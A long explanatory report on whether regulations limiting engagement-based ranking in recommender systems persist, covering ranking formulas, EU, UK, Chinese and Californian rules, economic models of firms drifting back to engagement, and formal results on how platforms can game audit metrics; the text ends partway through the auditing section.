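# Can rules on what recommender systems optimise last when engagement pays?

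## What a recommender objective is and how rules reach it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X use them to fill the home feed, YouTube to pick the next video, and Amazon to suggest products. The order matters because people seldom look through everything on offer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* notes that Instagram users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, by the company's own figure.

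Engagement is measured user behaviour, such as clicks, comments, shares, watch time and return visits. Engagement ranking orders items mainly by how much of this behaviour each is predicted to produce. Most large platforms rank this way, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms.

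Critics link optimising for engagement with lost sleep among teenagers and feeds full of outrage. Since 2022, the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and several US states have made rules that cover it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025) counts more than 75 bills on the design of algorithms that US lawmakers introduced between 2023 and April 2025, of which more than a dozen became law.

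Rules against engagement ranking require a firm to act against a source of its income while leaving it in control of the software. The firm can comply at first and later move back towards engagement ranking, through one large decision or many small ones. In this report, drift means any such move made while the rule is still in force. How easily drift happens depends on how ranking works and on which part of the system the rule covers.

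### How a feed gets its order

As Meta describes it, Facebook's software first gathers recent posts from the user's friends, groups and pages, leaving out posts that break the content rules. More than 100 models then estimate how the user would respond to each post. They use thousands of signals, such as the time of day, how long the user tends to watch videos and how many comments the post already has. The software combines these estimates into one "relevance score" per post and sorts the posts by score. It then spaces out posts from the same page or group and mixes in ads and recommended posts from elsewhere.

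X's feed has the same general shape, and the company has published more of the detail. The description that X (2026) released in May lists fifteen actions a user might take on a post, from liking, replying and reposting to blocking the author. One model estimates the probability of each action, and the score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The software then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and shows the highest-scoring posts. The description does not include the values of the weights. Production formulas have the weighted sum at their core but are usually messier, and Cunningham and colleagues put the number of extra terms and context-dependent adjustments in the hundreds.

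Some of the predictions are not about engagement. In 2019 Facebook began asking users "Is this post worth your time?" and using the answers in its ranking, according to Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021). Only a small fraction of users see a survey question, so platforms train a model on the answers they get and use it to predict the rest. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 paper's workshop said they used surveys about individual items. Meta still lists "worth your time" among its predictions, but not in the group of models it uses most.

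A small example with invented numbers shows how much hangs on the weights. Post A is a provocative opinion. Its predicted probability of a click is 0.10, of a comment 0.04, and of the user calling it "worth my time" 0.20. Post B is a clear explanation of a tax change, with 0.06, 0.01 and 0.60. Suppose the platform gives a click a weight of 1, a comment 5 and the survey answer nothing:

A: 1 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.04 + 0 × 0.20 = 0.30

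B: 1 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.01 + 0 × 0.60 = 0.11

The opinion scores much higher. Suppose a rule, or a voluntary change, then lowers the comment weight to 1 and raises the survey weight to 0.5. The opinion (A) now scores 0.24 and the tax explainer (B) scores 0.37, so the explainer ranks first.

The platform can undo this without changing any weights. Its engineers retrain the "worth my time" model on watch time, so that it now estimates whether the user will watch or read to the end. People tend to finish provocative posts, so the new model gives A 0.50 and B 0.30. A ranks first again, although the signal's name and weight are unchanged.

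| Setting (weights for click, comment, "worth my time") | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 0 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 1, 1, 0.5, third model retrained on watch time | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 1, 6, 0.5, original third model | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The retraining need not go that far, since a model trained partly on surveys and partly on watch time could be enough. A leads B by 0.07 on clicks and comments together, and the third signal has a weight of one half, so A wins once B's advantage on that signal falls from 0.40 to below 0.14.

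A model meant to predict survey answers can drift towards watch time without anyone acting in bad faith. Survey answers are scarce and watch time exists for every view, so an engineer has a legitimate reason to add watch time to improve the model's coverage. The survey models that Cunningham and colleagues describe already take engagement data as an input. One platform told them that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' actual answers. When a model that does aim to predict survey answers is this inaccurate, an outsider would struggle to distinguish it from one that has drifted towards watch time.

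The last row of the table shows a cruder route. A rule that fixed the survey weight at 0.5 but didn't restrict the other weights would permit it. A platform could also keep post B out of the candidate pool, or lower its rank in the adjustments after scoring, without changing the formula.

### Which objective?

An objective is the quantity a recommender system is built or trained to maximise. The term is ambiguous in a way that matters for regulation, because a platform pursues objectives at several levels at once. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels. The highest consists of company goals, such as daily active users and revenue. The second consists of team goals for a period of six to twelve months, which the company measures against a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on the older version of the product. The third is the launch test for individual changes, which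 typically lasts one or two weeks and uses measures such as clicks and impressions. The lowest is the ranking formula itself.

A rule about the formula does not constrain the three levels above it. A team barred from using predicted comments in ranking could still test twenty versions of a compliant formula for a fortnight each, launch whichever brings the most impressions, and do the same next quarter. The feed would move towards engagement even though no forbidden term ever entered the code, because the team chooses versions by engagement.

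Recommender systems optimise for engagement partly for technical reasons. A company may care about revenue or satisfied users, but its software can't use either goal directly to choose which post to show a particular person at a particular moment. It can use engagement, because each post shown either gets a response or doesn't. The Knight First Amendment Institute calls engagement a proxy for the higher goals, meaning a measurable signal that stands in for something hard to measure.

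A platform funded by advertising sells space in front of its users, so it can show more ads to those who stay longer and come back more often. West, Novelli and colleagues point out in *Recommender Systems as Commercial Speech* that attention also yields data, which the company can sell or use to improve its recommendations. An objective that cuts time on the service visibly reduces revenue in the current quarter, while any benefits to the company tend to come later.

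Engagement can be measured in several ways, and the choice of measure changes the feed. YouTube maximised clicks until 2012, and clickbait thumbnails spread across the site. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The company then gave weight to watch time, accepted a short-term fall in clicks and reported better long-term retention. According to *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025), which draws on patents, leaked documents and company posts from five platforms, people break off sooner from intense experiences, so a service that maximises watch time tends to recommend calmer material. A rule against "engagement ranking" that covered only comments and shares would therefore hardly apply to YouTube.

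### Five kinds of rule

Legislators have tried to regulate recommender systems in different ways. They can make a platform disclose its ranking criteria, make it offer an alternative feed, ban a design feature, require it to assess and reduce risk, or limit the objective itself. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, does three of these.

Disclosure rules are the lightest. Article 27 of the Act requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. These must include at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance (Council of the European Union, 2022). China similarly requires providers to publicise the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms of their recommendation services. In practice, the European disclosures are thin. The Knight-Georgetown Institute,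 which wants much fuller ones, found none that covered both all the relevant data sources and how the platform judges the system's success.

A platform like the one in the example could truthfully write "we consider clicks, comments and whether you will find a post worth your time" both before and after the retraining. Even published code may not reveal the change, because the "worth my time" signal changed its meaning in the training data. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X released the code for its feed on 20 January 2026 and that Elon Musk promised a new release every four weeks. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, pointed out that the training data and the final model were missing. The May update added a small pre-trained model that outsiders can run, but they cannot use it to learn how the full-size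 model behaves on the live service.

A required alternative feed lets users leave the main feed without changing how that feed works. Article 38 requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to provide, for each recommender system, at least one option "not based on profiling". Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's interests or behaviour. The Council's 2022 text names only platforms, while the wording in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* also covers very large search engines. The first designated companies have had to comply since August 2023.

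Article 38 restricts the use of one input, the user's profile, but does not restrict the objective. A non-profiled feed is often chronological, but a list of the items currently getting the most clicks nationwide also qualifies, and that is engagement ranking without personalisation. China's 2022 provisions contain a broader version of the same right. Article 17, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), lets users of any covered service refuse targeting based on individual characteristics or turn off algorithmic recommendation.

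California's SB 976, law since September 2024, bans a design feature. Providing an "addictive feed" to a minor without verifiable parental consent is unlawful, according to the California Attorney General's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). Notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. also need parental consent. Minors can still search, follow accounts and see a chronological feed. The banned feature is, roughly, selection based on information about the user, and the ban applies whatever the selection is meant to maximise. Without consent, a feed tuned for a child's long-term satisfaction is as unlawful as one tuned for watch time.

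The law is only partly in effect. A federal appeals court let most of it take effect in September 2025 while a trade association's constitutional challenge continues, and for now it binds companies only where they have "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor, as Project DISCO's *Case Note* records. The Attorney General must adopt rules on age checks and parental consent by 1 January 2027, and a draft came out in May 2026. The department is reviewing comments from a 45-day public comment period, and the state's Office of Administrative Law must also review the rules.

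A duty to assess and reduce risk reaches further into a company's internal decisions but specifies less about what it must do. The EU's systemic-risk duty is in Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act. Very large platforms must assess at least once a year how their services contribute to listed risks, which include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on elections, minors, and physical and mental well-being. They must examine the design of their recommender systems, among other factors. They must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks, which may include "testing and adapting" their recommender systems. Independent auditors check compliance every year under Article 37.

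This EU rule has the best chance of catching the retrained model, because it concerns what the system does, whatever the company calls its signals. But the company writes the assessment itself. It must also write one before deploying any function likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks, and it initially decides whether retraining one predictor among a hundred counts as deploying such a function.

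The UK's Online Safety Act 2023, enforced by the communications regulator Ofcom, follows a similar pattern. Services must assess how their design, including their algorithms, could expose users to illegal content and children to harmful content, and then take proportionate steps. The child-safety duties have applied since July 2025. In its code for those duties, Ofcom tells services with riskier recommender systems to keep certain harmful material out of children's feeds. A service can fully comply by filtering out that material and still rank the rest by predicted watch time.

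Few rules limit the objective itself. The clearest is Article 8 of China's provisions, in force since 1 March 2022, which forbids providers to set up algorithmic models that violate law or ethics "by leading users to addiction or excessive consumption" and requires them to examine their models, data and outcomes regularly. Providers able to influence public opinion must also file the type of algorithm and a self-assessment with the authorities, and update the filing within ten working days of any change in that information.

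Even this limit does not cap the weight on watch time or specify how much use amounts to addiction, so its force depends on how officials read it. Where no other law supplies a penalty, the fine runs from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), although the authorities can also suspend a service's updates. Other articles in the regulation require providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", so the government has taken the power to decide what a feed should promote as well as what it may not maximise.

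The Digital Services Act has no equivalent to Article 8. The closest is an argument based on Article 25, which prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate. In *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, written for the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon, Szymielewicz argues that systematically optimising for impulsive behaviour may amount to manipulation if users have no meaningful way to express considered preferences. This is an advocate's reading, and Article 25 mentions the design and operation of interfaces but not ranking.

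### Three senses of durability

Asking whether a rule "lasts" can mean three things, and they come apart.

Legal survival means that no court annuls the rule and no legislature repeals or weakens it. Continued compliance means that companies still do what the rule requires some years after adoption, when public attention has moved on and the engineers who built the compliant version have left. Continued effect means that the rule still changes what it was meant to change, such as what people see or how long they stay.

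Article 38 shows how a rule can manage the first two and fail the third. It has survived so far. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, to lift the duty to offer users of its store an option not based on profiling. The court dismissed the action. The article remains in force but still faces a political threat, since Szymielewicz already writes of an upcoming revision of the Act.

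She reports that all the very large platforms have developed alternative feeds, though how well they comply is debatable. Article 27 requires the switch between options to be "directly and easily accessible", but researchers she cites found most of the alternative feeds hard to reach and poorly understood.

None of the platforms makes the alternative feed its default. The alternatives are chronological or show what is trending, few people choose them, and many who try one go back. Szymielewicz is a campaigner and gives no usage figures, so the size of the failure is uncertain. Her claim that few people use the alternatives is easier to believe, because Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom work for platforms, also found that controls over ranking often have low usage. If nearly everyone stays on the profiled feed, most people see the same engagement ranking they would have seen without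 Article 38.

Article 38 sets no standard for the quality of the non-profiled feed and no minimum for its use, so a platform can let the feed get worse for years without breaking the rule. The platform also has a reason to do so, because it earns more when people leave that feed. If the article was only meant to give people a choice, it has arguably succeeded even if few people choose the feed. But usage figures alone can't show whether people are rejecting a good alternative or a poor one.

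## Economic models: when a firm gains by returning to engagement ranking

A platform funded by advertising always has a reason to return to engagement ranking, since more attention brings more revenue. Whether it does so depends on the penalty it expects, how it rewards its staff, what its rivals do and how its users respond. Economists and computer scientists have modelled all four factors. Some of the models were originally about burglars or schoolteachers, and they fit a ranking team only loosely in places.

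### What a fine has to outweigh

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. The expected utility of an offence is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money and U the offender's utility function. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, the expression reduces to Y − p × f, so the offence pays whenever Y is larger than p × f.

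A company that drifts collects its gain year after year until a regulator stops it. Let g be the extra profit per year, T the number of years until a decision, p the chance that a decision against the company ever comes, and F the fine. Drift pays if

g × T > p × F

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can set the fine, F, at up to 6% of a very large platform's annual worldwide turnover, according to *Enforcement and Penalties under the EU Digital Services Act*, a guide from the advertising-industry body EDAA. An invented platform has a turnover of 100, and drift adds 3 a year to its profit. A decision to fine it would take three years and has a 0.3 chance of happening. The platform gains 9 over that time and, if the fine is the maximum, expects to pay 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. Even if the maximum fine were certain, it would pay 6 and keep 3.

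| Change to the example | Gain from drift | Expected fine | Does drift pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Decision certain | 9 | 6 | Yes |
| Cap doubled to 12% of turnover | 9 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Decision after six months | 1.5 | 1.8 | No |

To deter this company through the cap alone, legislators would have to raise it to 30% of turnover. The Commission could deter the company through speed alone by reaching its decision within about seven months. No increase in the chance of a decision would be enough by itself.

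The example understates the gain by counting only three years of it, although in seven cases out of ten no decision comes and the company can carry on. It also understates the costs by leaving out lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation. A bigger omission is that the Act sets the cap by worldwide turnover but restrains ranking only in the EU. If a quarter of the platform's turnover came from the EU and drift added 3% there, the gain would be 0.75 a year, or 2.25 over three years. The expected fine of 1.8 would still be less than the gain, but not by much. It would exceed the gain if the chance of a decision were 38%, or if the decision came within two years and four months.

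*Article 76* of the Act also allows the Commission to impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day that a platform fails to comply. At the full rate, the invented platform would pay 5 a year, against a gain of at most 3, so continuing to drift loses money once the Commission has found a breach and imposed that rate. But the penalties run only from a date set in the decision (Prighter, *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*), so they don't recover what the company earned before then.

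Speed therefore matters more than the size of the cap. In the inequality, halving T helps exactly as much as doubling F, but a regulator with better data and more staff might cut three years to three months, and a fine would have to reach 72% of turnover to have the same effect. The periodic penalty can also help, because the Commission can use it before a final decision to make a platform hand over information, admit inspectors or obey interim measures. Apart from that penalty, the fine for withholding information is at most 1% of turnover, which is less than the 3% a year a platform could gain from the drift it hides.

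In Becker's own analysis, the cheapest way to deter offenders who are indifferent to risk is to catch very few and fine them enormously, because catching offenders costs public money while a fine merely transfers money. Becker thought this helped explain why governments had often combined harsh punishments with small police forces. A 6% cap on fines rules this approach out, so a European regulator has to spend money on detection.

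The company can also drift back to engagement ranking in very small steps. Suppose this earns it only 0.5 a year but lowers the chance of a decision against it to 0.05. Over three years it gains 1.5, and its expected penalty is 0.3. The gain is still five times the expected penalty, and a regulator with limited staff has less reason to open a case.

### What staff get paid to improve

Becker's offender is one person weighing one decision, whereas on a platform hundreds of engineers make small decisions. Few of them ever compare a gain with a fine, and they respond instead to the goal their managers judge them by.

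Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is the teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Supporters of such pay expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

In the two-task version, the worker divides effort between a measured task (1) and an unmeasured one (2). The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate α on the measured result. The bonus rate that is best for both sides together is

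α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ measures how much harder one task becomes when the worker puts more effort into the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

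Suppose the measurement is perfect, so the denominator is 1, and let B₁ = 1, C₁₂ = 0.5 and C₂₂ = 1. The best bonus rate is 1 if the unmeasured task is worthless (B₂ = 0), 0.5 if B₂ is 1, and zero if B₂ is 2. An employer can therefore do best by paying no bonus for a task it values, even when it can measure that task perfectly. When the two tasks draw on exactly the same hours, any bonus on the measured task leads the worker to spend all of them on that task.

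A ranking team has the same problem because sessions are easy to count, while the accuracy of the "worth my time" survey model is hard to check. An engineer whose bonus depends on sessions is rewarded for working on a watch-time feature but not for checking the survey model. A regulator can create the same distortion if it inspects only the weight on the survey signal, because that gives the company no reason to keep the signal accurate.

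Holmstrom and Milgrom derive several remedies. An employer can pay a flat wage, restrict the activities that compete for the worker's time, or split the work so that one person earns a bonus for the easily measured tasks and another does the rest on flatter pay. A platform could take engagement out of its ranking staff's bonuses, or assign the survey model to people who have no growth target.

These remedies depend on an employer who wants both tasks done. If a platform's managers value compliance only because it avoids fines, B₂ is small. The expected fine in the example above was a fifth of the gain. Using 0.2 as a rough stand-in for B₂ gives a best bonus rate of 0.9, almost the same as without the rule. Weak deterrence thus leads to strong engagement bonuses, which managers have little reason to change on their own.

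Firms weaken incentives when they care about something they cannot measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains in which franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. They attribute the difference to who owns the restaurant's long-term value, the franchisee or the company. A platform that saw its users' trust as a similar long-term asset would have its own reason to pay ranking staff differently.

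### What rivals do

A company may be willing to limit engagement ranking but still fear losing users to a competitor that does not. The table below gives invented yearly profits for two platforms, with platform A's profit first in each cell.

| | B restrains its ranking | B ranks by engagement |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains its ranking** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **A ranks by engagement** | 12, 5 | 8, 8 |

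Platforms A and B each earn 10 if neither uses engagement ranking and 8 if both do. But A earns more by using it whatever B does, getting 12 instead of 10 if B refrains and 8 instead of 5 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so without a rule both use engagement ranking and earn 8 each.

With an expected penalty of 2.5 a year for engagement ranking, A's best choice depends on B. If B restrains itself, A gets 10 for restraint and 9.5 for drift, so it complies. If B drifts, A gets 5 for restraint and 5.5 for drift, so it drifts. Each company prefers restraint only if it expects its rival to comply, so the same penalty can support full compliance or none. Visible enforcement against one company therefore also affects the other's decision, as does a rumour that the regulator is ignoring violations. Only an expected penalty above 3 secures restraint regardless of what each company believes about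 the other.

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, show how such a game can arise. In their model, each platform chooses how "addictive" to make its service. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but each further minute on it is more tempting once the user has joined. Their examples are intrusive notifications, infinite scrolling and feeds of poor content that people nevertheless watch. The user sees how addictive each platform is, decides which ones to join and divides limited attention among them. Platforms earn money in proportion to the attention they get.

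When attention is scarce, a monopolist chooses no addictiveness, because the user already gives it every available minute. Two competing platforms always choose some, because each can take minutes from the other even though neither can increase the total. If the total is completely fixed, both could reduce addictiveness together and lose nothing. The result reverses when attention is plentiful. A monopolist then degrades its service until the user barely wants to join, while a competitor can limit addictiveness by giving the user an alternative.

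The case that matters most for regulation is one in which addictive features are costly to build. If the cost is high enough, competing platforms spend more on these features than is good for their own profits, and a common limit on addictiveness raises every platform's profit. The platforms then have a reason to welcome a rule, but someone still has to enforce it, because each would exceed the limit if it alone could.

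Ichihashi and Kim test two other policies, limits on time online and a change of business model. A cap on total time online can reduce addictiveness, but never to zero when platforms compete, because each still tries to win more of the remaining time. A separate time limit for each service could eliminate it. Users won't achieve this by limiting their own use, because no single user's limit changes how a platform designs its product. Under the second policy, a platform that charges a fixed price and sells no attention chooses zero addictiveness. Users can still end up worse off than with the free, addictive service because of the price they pay.

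The model has a single representative user, who can see in advance how addictive a service is and gains nothing from being where their friends are. The harm from competition also depends on features that lower quality to increase the time users spend. If a feature makes a service both better and harder to stop using, competition improves quality however scarce attention is. Engagement ranking probably has some effects of both kinds, so the model cannot show how much of it companies would be glad to see limited.

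Rules that cover only some competitors leave the others free to take users. The EU's systemic-risk duty, for example, applies only to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users. In the invented game, deterring a large platform from returning to engagement ranking takes an expected penalty above 3 when its smaller rival is free to return, but 2 would be enough if the rival reliably didn't. Meta's 2026 settlement in the United States contains a clause tied to rivals.

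### Users who stay without being satisfied

Competition disciplines a platform only if dissatisfied users leave. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) used online experiments with more than 1,000 US college students to test whether staying on a platform means that users benefit from it. They first asked how much users would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the usual economic standard, both products make their users much better off.

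The researchers then asked about a deactivation that would cover all participating students at the user's university, including the user. On average, users were now willing to pay $28 for such a deactivation of TikTok and $10 for one of Instagram. Some 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users placed a negative value on the product's existence. They used it largely because others did, and the reason they gave most often was fear of missing out. Users still valued navigation apps highly when everyone would lose them, so a general dislike of technology does not explain the result. The *American Economic Review* published a later version, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), with the same reversal from positive to negative average value.

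The experiment measured the value of whole platforms to American students, so it provides no direct evidence about ranking. It does weaken a common defence of engagement ranking, that people would leave if they disliked the result. When users are in a trap of this kind, a platform can move some way from what they want before they leave. Bursztyn and colleagues add that companies gain from making it more unpleasant to be a non-user, which would make the trap harder to escape.

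### Users at odds with themselves

The models so far assume that the platform knows what it is doing. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) instead models a platform that can observe only its users' behaviour, and that can fail them badly even though its only aim is to make them happy.

The user in their model has two selves. The thoughtful self decides whether to open the app and would like to stop after a while. The impulsive self reaches for the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, much as people finish a bowl of crisps they wish the host had taken away. The thoughtful self gets an average value of v from each item and could get W from doing something else. After each item, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability q. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p.

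A visit then has two stretches. In the first, the thoughtful self is interested and gains v − W per item, for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, that self has had enough, but the impulsive self keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes W. Adding up gives

net value of a visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

length of a visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

A higher p makes the visit longer and less valuable. The figures below use v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

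| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (p) | Length of visit, in items | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The platform observes only the middle column, where visits get longer with each change until, past a certain point, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can vary only p, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero.

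Visits can also become both longer and more valuable if the platform improves its content so that v and q rise while p stays at zero. Session data alone cannot show whether a longer visit is also a more valuable one. In a mixed case, where more tempting items are also somewhat better, engagement and value rise together at first and then diverge. Assuming that engagement is always bad would therefore be as mistaken as assuming that it is always good.

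Fines deter people who know they are breaking a rule. A well-meaning team that takes longer visits as a sign of happier users will gradually return to engagement ranking, believing that it is improving the product, and a higher fine won't change this unless the team also gets better information. Surveys are one source of that information, which is a reason to keep watch time from slowly replacing survey answers in the survey model.

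The sudden exit depends on the strong assumptions that there is only one user and that this user correctly predicts the value of a visit. A real platform has millions of users who would leave at different points, so it would see gradual departures long before everyone left. Retention data is therefore more useful to an attentive company than it is in the model.

### When restraint pays for itself

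A company may gain by ranking less for engagement if doing so keeps users for longer, and the rule then costs little to enforce. Critics of platforms tend to underrate this argument. When a user leaves, the company loses years of advertising revenue, so a small change in the rate of departure can outweigh a large change in what the company earns per month.

Suppose that under restrained ranking a user brings in 1.00 a month and 2% of users leave each month, while under engagement ranking a user brings in 1.10 and 3% leave. The average revenue from a user over their whole stay is monthly revenue divided by the monthly rate of leaving. That is 1.00/0.02 = 50 under restrained ranking and 1.10/0.03 = 36.7 under engagement ranking. A company that looked far enough ahead would therefore choose restrained ranking even without regulation.

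| Period over which the company counts revenue | Restrained ranking | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.94 | 3.20 |
| 12 months | 10.76 | 11.23 |
| 24 months | 19.21 | 19.01 |
| The user's whole stay | 50.0 | 36.7 |

Whether a firm gains from restraint depends on its time horizon. With these numbers, restraint moves ahead only in the 22nd month. Cunningham and colleagues report that teams at the large platforms typically have goals for six to twelve months and test individual changes for a week or two. A company can therefore sincerely want long-term retention and still approve changes that reduce it, one test at a time.

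Some evidence suggests that shallow engagement is a poor predictor of whether users stay. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) finds that saving items and exploring a topic in depth are among the best predictors of long-term retention, while high volumes of shallow browsing are often a misleading signal. A platform that optimised for these predictors would rank items differently from one that counted clicks. But the same study finds that people return sooner after longer sessions, by a median of about 2.2 hours when the dividing line is five minutes. These findings are correlations, and keen users may simply do more of everything. Taken at face value, they favour deeper engagement, but not necessarily less engagement.

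De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, make a related case for fairness rules. Spreading attention among more creators at every step can reduce engagement now, but over time it may keep creators from leaving and users from losing interest. They also warn that one-off corrections may fail, because continuing feedback between recommendations and behaviour can bring the old pattern back.

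YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time is the best-known example of a platform accepting a short-term loss for a long-term gain. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, give two explanations for the switch. Watch time was a better sign that viewers liked a video, and it also converts directly into advertising impressions. Both explanations can be true. The switch shows that a company will give up a bad measure of engagement for a more profitable one, so it supports the retention argument less than it first appears to.

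Restraint also pays only if engagement ranking drives users away. In the example, it drives away an extra 1% each month. If fear of missing out keeps those users and 2% leave either way, engagement ranking is worth more than restraint over any horizon (55 against 50 in the example). The gap widens if the restrained feed loses users to a more gripping competitor. Easy switching therefore favours restraint only where people choose a service by how they feel about it afterwards.

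Software that chooses on a user's behalf might change this. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026), a user's agent collects offers from several platforms, makes its own shortlist and uses feedback after a purchase to update each platform's reputation. The paper also cites earlier research in which competition between recommenders did not align market outcomes with what users value. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) models a similar market and asks when competition leaves users better off than a single fixed platform. The factors it considers are the number of platforms, the length of the relationship and the way agents update their records. Platforms in that model can also make an item look more relevant by changing only its description, so an agent with a poor memory would be easy to exploit.

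The remaining condition, measurement, is hard to meet. Suppose fifty small changes contribute equally to the extra 1% of users who leave each month. Each change adds 0.02 percentage points a month, or 0.01 in a two-week test. If 1% of users leave in any fortnight, the test needs about 16 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even that assumes people start leaving at once. De Pasquale and colleagues note that sparse data and delayed feedback make long-term outcomes difficult to optimise in practice. A holdout that runs for a year or more would capture the combined effect of all fifty changes, but it would keep many users on an old product.

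Subscriptions tie a company's income more closely to retention. For this reason, *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) treats retention as the ultimate goal for services that match two groups of people, such as dating sites, and chooses recommendations by how much they raise the chance that both people stay. An advertising platform also earns more when users stay for longer, but its interest in retention is weaker because it also earns from each additional minute of use.

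Even a patient company with perfect data would have limited reason to protect its users, because it only needs to keep them from leaving. In the two-selves example, a platform that could foresee the user's exit would raise p to 0.83 and no further. The user would stay, but their visits would be 50% longer than they wanted and they would get no net benefit.

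## Formal results on auditing: what a test can prove when the platform adapts

A fine deters drift only if the regulator can detect the drift, which requires measuring something about the feed. Ofcom, for example, has proposed that services collect safety metrics when they test their recommender systems. Once a company's legal position depends on a published number, its engineers can optimise for that number directly. This is another case of Goodhart's law. YouTube had a reason to replace clicks as its measure, but a platform that dislikes a rule benefits from keeping a measure it can easily satisfy.

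Researchers have proved several results about what such tests can establish, but most of this work models systems that give yes-or-no answers, such as loan approvals, so parts of it apply to feeds only by analogy.

### Equivalent posts with different scores

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, model a feed directly, starting from the fact that a platform can present the same content in several ways. It can change a video's thumbnail or caption, choose among near-identical posts, or show a summary in place of the original. Each version is a "variant", and the auditor groups variants with the same meaning into a class. One example class contains four sentences that express hatred of women in slightly different words.

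The auditor publishes the classes in advance, along with a detector that gives each variant v a score m(v) between 0 and 1 for how harmful it looks. The platform then chooses x(v), the share of its recommendations that go to each variant. The metric is the average score of what it shows:

M = Σ x(v) × m(v)

The platform passes if M is no higher than a limit τ, the "audit budget". The auditor cares about H, the share of recommendations that are harmful. The platform picks whichever mix of recommendations gets the most engagement while still passing.

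These are five of the ten variants in Burnat and Davidson's invented catalogue:

| Variant | Harmful? | Detector's score | Highest score in its class | Value to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most engaging harmless item | No | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Harmful class 1, original | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Harmful class 1, altered | Yes | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Harmful class 2, original | Yes | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
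| Harmful class 2, altered | Yes | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Suppose the budget is 0.20. A platform that showed only the original version of class 1 would score 0.95 and fail. If it showed only the altered version, it would score 0.15 and pass, although every recommendation would be harmful. It would also earn 0.82, the most any mix in the catalogue can earn. A platform can do this whenever two variants in a harmful class have different scores, because moving recommendations from the higher-scoring variant to the lower-scoring one reduces M without changing H.

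Burnat and Davidson's repair is to give every variant the highest score in its class. Swapping variants then has no effect on M, and the platform can improve its score only by showing less of the class. The repaired metric also puts a ceiling on harm. Let α be the lowest class maximum among the harmful classes, which is 0.85 here. Every harmful recommendation now scores at least 0.85, so M is at least α × H, and a platform that passes must have

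H ≤ τ / α = 0.20 / 0.85 = 0.235

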